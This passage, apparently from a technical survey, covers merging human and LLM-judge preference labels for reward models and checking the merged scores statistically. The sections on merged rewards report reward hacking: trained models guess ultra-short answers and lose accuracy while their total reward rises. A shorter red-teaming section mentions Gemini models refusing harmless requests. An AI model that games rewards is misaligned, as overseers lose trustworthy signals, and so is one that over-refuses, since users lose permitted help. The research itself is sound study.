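To test pooling, Driss and colleagues took about 155,000 comparisons from Arena's users and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. Gemini agreed with the human votes 68% of the time, close to the 70% in the example. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 of Gemini's labels for other pairs, and on both together, and tested the models on expert-level prompts. Training on both sets did better than training on Gemini's labels alone, but no better than training on the human labels alone.

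The same data became useful once each pair had its own weight. The method learns the weights from a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set:

1. Give every training pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model for a while.
2. Calculate how a slightly higher weight for each pair would have changed the loss on the target set.
3. Raise the weights of pairs that help and lower those of pairs that do harm.
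4. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat.

With these weights, the mixture beat the human labels alone. Unlike a single weight per source, these weights can keep a judge's good labels and drop its bad ones. When the target set was science, mathematics and coding questions, weighting lowered the log loss on new questions of that kind from 0.663 to 0.557. A coin flip scores 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing about these questions.

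The target sets were large, at 3,000 and 6,796 pairs, and some runs overfitted them. Driss and colleagues tried different ways of splitting a fixed number of trusted pairs between learning the weights and ordinary training, and the best split used 250 pairs for the weights. A developer can also learn the weights with a small model and reuse them to train a larger one. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved a 7-billion-parameter model.

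*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses people to guide the automated judges. People label a small "gold" set, and language models label a much larger "silver" set. The developers train a reward model on the silver set, find the gold pairs it gets wrong and look for similar unlabelled pairs. Language models then label those pairs, using the most similar human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the reward model helps filter tens of millions of public comparisons without further human work.

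An early version of the pipeline gained nothing from 12 million uncurated pairs. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

How annotators worked also made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for labels from annotators who had written guidelines for each pair, a search engine and other tools. "Human label" is therefore too broad a category for setting weights, because careful checks and quick opinions can differ as much as labels from two separate sources.

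Routing saves human effort by choosing which comparisons people label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels and picks the mixture with the best prediction. The paper's own method gives people the comparisons that should most improve how well the labels represent different groups. It uses an AI's probabilities as labels for the rest and trains the final model on both kinds of label.

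Synthetic data can do better than human labels. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written criterion, such as citing primary sources, and generates prompts and answers to fit it. One judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and another scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. The method keeps pairs in which one answer scores higher on both and the criterion explains much of the gap.

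Qwen3-8B scored 86.3 on an instruction-following test after training on 20,000 such synthetic pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scored 84.5 after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs. On creative writing, it scored 74.5 with the synthetic pairs and 59.0 with the human-labelled ones. But each result comes from a single training run, and the criteria came from the same human-labelled dataset, so people still supplied the standards.

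### Adding factual checks to human preference

People often prefer a fluent answer with a mistake to a plain one without. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add explicit checks to an ordinary reward model:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y).

Here r_RM is the preference score and each a_i is the result of a check. A language model first selects the checks the prompt needs. To check facts, the system finds the claims on which two answers differ and searches for evidence only on those, which takes less work than checking every claim. To check instructions such as a word limit, it writes and runs a short program. All the weights were 1 in the tests.

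On three benchmarks, the average accuracy rose from 56.5% for the preference model to 72.5% for the full system. The gain depended on the checks, since accuracy on one benchmark fell from 73.1% to 55.4% when a language model scored the answers directly in place of both checks. Using a search engine lowered the average slightly, to 70.3%, possibly because it returned irrelevant pages. The benchmarks mostly test the kinds of error that the checks look for, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations.

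The checks also helped in training. Peng and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write several answers per prompt, then trained it on the best and worst of them. The model scored 54.8% on a trivia test before this training. Afterward, it scored 51.6% when the preference model alone picked the answers and 55.3% when the checks were included. The experiment used a cheaper version of the system, so even moderately good checks may prevent some of the drop.

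### Red-team findings as training data

Google tests Gemini by using some Gemini models as automated attackers and others as judges. The attackers use the judges' scores to improve their attacks. Google says this produces thousands of informative examples an hour, and it uses the failures to improve its evaluations and training data. Under these attacks, Gemini 1.5 Pro broke the rules on dangerous content in 43.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.3%. Because the attackers, judges and target are all Gemini models, they may share blind spots.

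A person should confirm that a red-team failure is real before it becomes training data. When some of Google's automated safety scores got worse, human reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or minor. Training on false alarms would teach a reward model to penalize harmless answers. Pairing each harmful response with a better response to the same prompt also helps the model learn from the difference between the answers rather than from the topic.

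The data should also include harmless requests that resemble the attacks. Google's Gemini 2.0 models broke safety rules less often than their predecessors but refused too many harmless requests. Limiting the number of pairs per goal keeps one easily found weakness from dominating the data, and keeping some goals out of training leaves them available for testing.

### How training exploits a merged reward

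The greatest danger in merging sources arises when a developer trains another model to earn high scores from the finished reward model. Suppose response quality has a standard deviation of 1, a careful source's rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a careless source's errors have a standard deviation of 2, all independent and normally distributed. A developer averages the two ratings for each of many responses and picks the response with the highest average. If that average is 3 points above the mean, the response's quality is on average only 1.45 points above the mean. Overrating by the careless source contributes another 1.45 points, and overrating by the careful source only 0.09.

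Weighting the sources by their precision (94% and 6%) raises the winner's expected quality to 2.43. But training can go beyond existing responses and may find a style that the careless source overrates by 50 points. Even at a weight of 6%, that error adds 3 points to the reward. The source's average reliability is a poor guide to its error on such a response, because the data used to measure reliability contained nothing like it.

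*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, hypothesizes that the reward models that match human preferences least closely are the easiest to exploit. More detailed evidence comes from experiments in which one reward is easier to earn than another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematical problems, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

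| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| The lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the two rewards had equal weights, the model stopped reasoning and guessed, because any short answer earned half of the maximum reward. Both rewards measured what they were supposed to, so the failure came from how they were combined.

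Cutting the weight on brevity failed partly because of the training algorithm, GRPO. It takes several responses to the same prompt and standardises each one's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If none of eight responses is correct and two are short, the short ones get a standardised reward of 1.73 whether the brevity weight is 0.5 or 0.1, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation shrink in proportion. Reducing the weight therefore has no effect on problems so hard that every response is wrong.

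In another test, the second reward went to any negative answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. A weight of 0.1 was safe for the 4-billion-parameter model but ruined a smaller one. A weight that works in a small trial may therefore fail in the real run.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0% within five training steps, while the total reward for accuracy, format and length rose from 1.445 to 1.973. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent trained on a sum of five rewards. In both cases, a developer who watched only the total would see steady progress.

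Merging can also protect against exploitation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that an image generator trained on a single automatic test tended to leave out backgrounds, and that adding other rewards reduced such shortcuts. This protection probably depends on whether a shortcut that raises one score lowers the others. Leaving out the background does lower the others, but in the mathematics experiment a wrong guess scored no lower than a long wrong answer.

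### Limiting the damage

If one reward clearly matters most, the others can be ignored unless it is satisfied, as in the last row of the table. Li and colleagues' rule gives a wrong answer 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. It lowered accuracy by about five points compared with rewarding correctness alone and shortened the answers by 44%. This approach needs a primary reward that is hard to fake, which unit tests may provide but a general preference score usually doesn't.

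Yuan and colleagues instead change the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. Across three mathematics tests, fixed weights lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 55.9% to 37.5%, while changing weights raised it to 60.7%. The method assumes every reward is valid. A noisy judge's scores are also unstable, so the method could give more weight to the least reliable source.

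An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models give response X scores of 2, 2 and 8, and response Y scores of 3, 3 and 3. X has the higher average, 4 to 3, but Y has the higher lowest score, 3 to 2. Y also ranks higher if the developer subtracts the standard deviation from the average, since it is 2.8 for X and 0 for Y. Both pessimistic rules therefore stop a single model's overrating from deciding the result.

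Pessimism works best when the models measure the same quality. In the brevity experiment, taking the lower reward meant that a long correct answer earned no reward, so the easiest way to earn any was to give a short guess that happened to be right. Li and colleagues also note that the members of an ensemble share systematic errors, which a penalty for disagreement cannot catch. Models trained on different sources should help more than copies trained on the same labels with different random seeds.

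Many developers also penalise the trained model for moving too far from its starting point. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that this penalty mostly delays reward exploitation. Runs with and without it exploited the reward in similar ways once they reached similar scores.

Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because they cover the responses that training has produced. Bai et al. retrained their preference models about once a week on comparisons of their newest models' answers, and Meta also collected new comparisons as Llama 2 changed. With a merged reward, the most useful responses to label are those with high total scores on which the sources disagree, because their scores are the most likely to result from one source's overrating. The developer should also label a random sample to catch errors that all the sources share.

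## Checking the merged model before relying on it

A merged model produces scores even when its assumptions are wrong, often with misleadingly narrow intervals. Most of the checks below need human labels that the model has never used, so a developer should set some aside before fitting anything.

### Held-out human labels

The most important check is whether the merged model predicts people's judgements better than a model fitted to human labels alone. The developer holds out a random sample of human labels from the target population, fits both models on the remaining data, and compares their log loss on the held-out labels. If the merged model's loss is not lower, the extra sources have not helped and the simpler model is the better choice.

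In the A/B example, suppose people really do prefer A 60% of the time. A model that predicts 60% has an expected log loss of 0.673. The pooled votes predict 70%, for a loss of 0.696, slightly worse than a coin flip's 0.693. Individual votes are so noisy that detecting the difference between the 60% and 70% predictions four times out of five takes about 700 held-out votes. Smaller gains are even harder to confirm. PPI++ cut the standard error from 3.5 to 3.1 points, which lowers the expected log loss by only about 0.0005. For a single win rate, the check can therefore reveal a serious bias but can rarely confirm a small improvement. It is more useful for models that predict votes prompt by prompt, where merging can change the predictions a lot.

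The human-only model has to be tuned well enough to be a fair comparison for the merged model. Maia Polo and colleagues tried many settings of the human-only factor model for their 30 random splits, so poor tuning can't explain their result. If the model is meant to handle new prompts, all votes on a prompt should go on the same side of the split. Nobody should adjust the judge's instructions after looking at the held-out labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* counts even informal tweaks as cheating, because the judge then looks more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere.

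The model should also be calibrated, meaning that people prefer the first answer in about 70% of the comparisons where the model gives it a 70% chance. With 100 such comparisons, chance alone can move the observed share by nine points. Good calibration is not enough, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated when the order of the answers is random.

### The same comparison by system, prompt type and rater group

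An average can hide large errors that cancel out. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three automated judges that decided whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents left errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

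Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated test with four agents and used one pair of error rates for all of them. The corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 points, the 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 runs ranked the agents correctly. Human labels on a random sample of each agent's runs reduced the largest bias to under 0.3 points.

Finer groups need far more labels. When Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 labels gave adequate coverage (at least five successes and five failures) for groups that made up only 21% of the target. Even 4,800 labels raised that share to only 80%. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms, and sixty separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce about three. Checking systems, prompt types and rater groups one at a time is therefore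 more sensible than checking every combination.

### Separating graders from systems

A regression can examine several of these differences at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The aim, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, is to assess the automated graders in the same analysis that answers the main research question. For ratings from 1 to 10, the model is an ordered logit on

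φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(system) + β₃(grader, system).

Here β₁ is how generous a grader is in general, β₂ is how good a system is, and β₃ is how much a grader favours a particular system. More terms can cover individual questions or answer length.

In one example, a person and an automated grader both mark two systems' answers to 50 questions. The fitted model shows that the automated grader is stricter and that system A is better. The strictness doesn't matter for the ranking because it lowers both systems' scores equally, but a difference in β₃ does. In the next example, two automated graders, each built on one of the systems, tend to favour their own system. The intervals partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues ask for more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

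For length, each grader has its own slope, which measures how much an extra word raises an answer's chance of winning. The difference between a grader's slope and people's slope is better evidence of bias than a positive slope alone, because longer answers may actually be better.

They also suggest ignoring an effect if its whole interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale. That range is too wide for comparing systems of similar quality, since an effect of 0.18 turns a tie into a 54.5% win rate. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how to read the model but not how common these biases are.

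### Removing sources and votes

The next step is to refit the model without each source in turn and check whether the ranking changes. If the ranking changes, it depends on that source, though that source may still be the only accurate one. If it stays the same, the remaining sources may share the removed source's bias, so removing all the judges from one developer together is also worthwhile. Having less data also shifts a ranking a little, and removing the same number of votes at random shows how much change to expect from that alone.

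Replacing a judge is a similar test. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, five other judges re-scored answers that the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had already scored. The comparison covered about 15 answers per system, so one changed verdict would move a system's pass rate by nearly seven percentage points.

A few votes can also change a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, drop the votes that support the ranking most, and refit the model to confirm that the ranking changes. In an older set of Arena data, removing two of 57,477 human votes changed which system ranked first. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. The flipping model would have given such upsets less weight.

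Rankings based on automated judges' votes were not clearly more or less fragile than those based on human votes. It took nine of 49,938 automated votes to change the top-ranked model on Arena's data, and 92 of 3,355 human votes on MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions.

The search can miss fragile rankings, and a fragile ranking may still be correct. When two systems are nearly tied, a few votes will always determine which comes first, so a leaderboard should show them as tied.

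### Comparing simulated and observed agreement

A fitted model can also simulate the judges' verdicts. If its assumptions are right, the simulated judges should agree with one another about as often as the real ones do.

For example, sources 2 and 3 in the earlier panel both favor long answers. The check would pass with only those two and source 1, but it fails when the independent fourth source is added. If all errors were independent, the other five pairwise agreements would predict an agreement of 0.08 between sources 2 and 3. The observed value is 0.30, which is seven standard errors higher with 1,000 items.

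Counting the items that every judge gets wrong is more revealing than measuring average agreement, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Items that every judge gets right can also show that errors are not independent. Kohli's nine judges were all correct on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but if their errors had been independent, most items would have received two to four wrong verdicts.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used simple models of this kind to predict the accuracy of a majority vote when all the votes came from the same judge. On two benchmarks, assuming independence gave median prediction errors of 7.8 and 9.3 points, and including the measured error correlation reduced them to 0.8 and 0.4 points. That is a strong result for one extra parameter, though the correlation was measured from the same votes.

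Simulation can also help explain why graders disagree. In another of their invented examples, Dubois and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and found that it was below zero. When they simulated the grades again without each grader's general strictness, α rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in how strict the graders were, and little from different opinions of particular answers.

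A model that passes can still mistake a taste that all the judges share for quality.

### Varying the assumptions

Some assumptions can't be tested with the available data, but a developer can find out how wrong they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the A/B example, the judge picks A in 70% of comparisons. Solving the misclassification formula for a tie shows that people prefer A as long as

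TPR + FPR < 2 × 0.70 = 1.40.

In the anchor sample, the two rates added up to 0.867 + 0.425 = 1.29. With the 75% ranges from the earlier section, the sum could reach 1.39, and A's corrected win rate would lie between 51% and 74%. With separate 95% ranges, the sum could reach 1.46, which would put A's corrected win rate at 42%. The judge's votes therefore support A's lead under the narrower ranges but not under the wider ones.

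Another approach is to add errors to the judge's verdicts and see whether the findings survive. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), which studies who contributes the ideas when people work with AI, added errors at rates of up to 30%, with 300 trials at each rate. All four main findings survived in at least half of the trials. That is a low bar, since a finding could meet it and still disappear in up to half of the trials. The added errors were also random, so the test could not show how a consistent bias would affect the findings.

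When judges' errors are correlated, the estimate also needs to be a range, because agreement between the judges only sets bounds on the truth. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses outside labels to set limits on the error rates. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, three judges had correlated errors and the true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41% to 60%. You can't tell from the judges' votes how much dependence to allow for, so that limit also has to come from human labels or be a stated assumption.

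The ranking should then include only the orderings that hold across the whole range. In 1,000 other simulations by Ameur and colleagues, rank ranges based on complete intervals always contained every true rank, while sorting the systems by interval midpoints never gave the exact order.

### Interval coverage and small samples

To check the intervals, a developer can take a large set of human labels, hide most of them, calculate an interval from the rest, and see whether it contains the value from the full set. Repeating this a thousand times gives a good estimate of how often the interval contains that value. Chen and colleagues ran this test on Arena's votes with a tenth of the labels visible. Leaving a larger fraction visible makes the intervals look more reliable than they are, because the visible labels are also part of the full set. With half of them visible, a correct 95% interval would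 contain the full-set value more than 99% of the time.

Subsamples should be drawn in a way that respects how the data are grouped. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems did ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 19% of trials, compared with 3.5% when the analysis treated each project as a unit. Subsampling can't reveal a problem that affects all the human labels, such as raters who don't represent the target population.

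*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026) introduces evalstats, a free Python package for small evaluations. It uses prediction-powered inference to correct averages, intervals and nine common statistical tests. The package gives no results for fewer than 15 human labels, and the paper recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. The paper advises against using the LLM judge at all if the squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge and the human labels is below 0.2.

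For samples smaller than 100, the paper also warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data. In its simulations, these intervals were nearly always too narrow. For a single pass rate, it recommends the Wilson interval, which stays reasonable even when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail.

A correction can still be necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with biased judges and five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's κ, was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error gives narrow intervals, so even a small bias that favours one condition looks statistically significant.

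In a test on 860 real essays by students learning English, trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six automated judges did (p = 0.0002), although its weighted κ with the raters was 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Over 300 random draws of 30 labelled essays per topic, the corrected overall test found a difference 5% of the time, as it should when there is none, whereas testing the uncorrected scores would have found one every time.

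### Reliability of single verdicts

A model can rank systems well and still be wrong about many individual answers, which matters to anyone who uses the verdicts one at a time. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, published in October, estimate which of a panel's verdicts are most likely to be wrong, without human labels. Their method predicts each judge's probability for an item from the other judges' responses, and combines three warning signs:

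- u, how close the panel's average predicted probability is to 50%
- c, how uncertain the judges' own probabilities are and how far they depart from the predictions
- s, how much the probabilities change when the answers swap places or the instructions change

Each sign becomes a percentile relative to other items, and the risk score is

1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, for example, give a risk of 0.79. This is a relative score, not a 79% chance of error.

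| Benchmark | Majority-vote errors, all items | Errors in the lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (mixed questions) | 21.0% | 16.0% |

On average, 14.7% of the verdicts in the lowest-risk half were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. The score also did better than the simpler methods on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. One unanimous but wrong verdict on Chatbot Arena got a very high risk score because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. The last two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their figures are rough.

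The score helps people decide which verdicts to review first. But an error that all the judges make confidently, whatever the order or instructions, will look low-risk. People should therefore also review a random sample of low-risk verdicts.

### When to check again

A new system needs fresh human labels on its own answers. The developer can check a new version of the judge without new human labels by running it on the old anchor sample, where the existing labels are still valid, and estimating its error rates again. A changed attack procedure needs new human labels on the responses it obtains, even if the target system and the judge are the same. A clear shift in users' prompts calls for a new random sample of those prompts.

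Ordinary 95% intervals become less reliable when they are checked repeatedly. Ameur and colleagues recalculated them after every item in 200 simulated runs of 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%. A confidence sequence assumes that the system and the mix of tasks stay the same, so any update to the system requires a new sequence.

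### What to do when an assumption fails

When judges appear to share errors, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* suggests adding a common factor if the correlations affect the whole panel, and direct links between judges if particular pairs agree too often. The table gives a fallback for each main assumption.

| Assumption | Sign that it fails | Data that would test it | Fallback |
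|---|---|---|---|
| All sources reflect one shared score | Sources or rater groups put the same systems in clearly different orders | Judgements of the same pairs by each source or group | Separate scores, combined with openly chosen weights |
| Errors are independent once the true quality is known | Judges agree more often than in data simulated from the model | At least four sources on the same items, and some human labels | A model with shared factors or links between judges; count items, not votes |
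| The judge's error rates are stable | The rates differ by system, prompt type or length of answer | Human labels on random answers from each system | Separate corrections, or PPI++ with new labels for each system |
| A few factors explain most differences (low rank) | The human-only model predicts some kinds of prompt better | Several human labels per prompt in those categories | Fine-tuning on human labels, or reporting only corrected averages |
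| The anchors represent the target | The judge's verdicts or the mix of prompts differ between the anchors and the target | A random sample of target prompts with labels from the target raters | Reweighting; new labels or wide bounds for kinds of prompt with no anchors |
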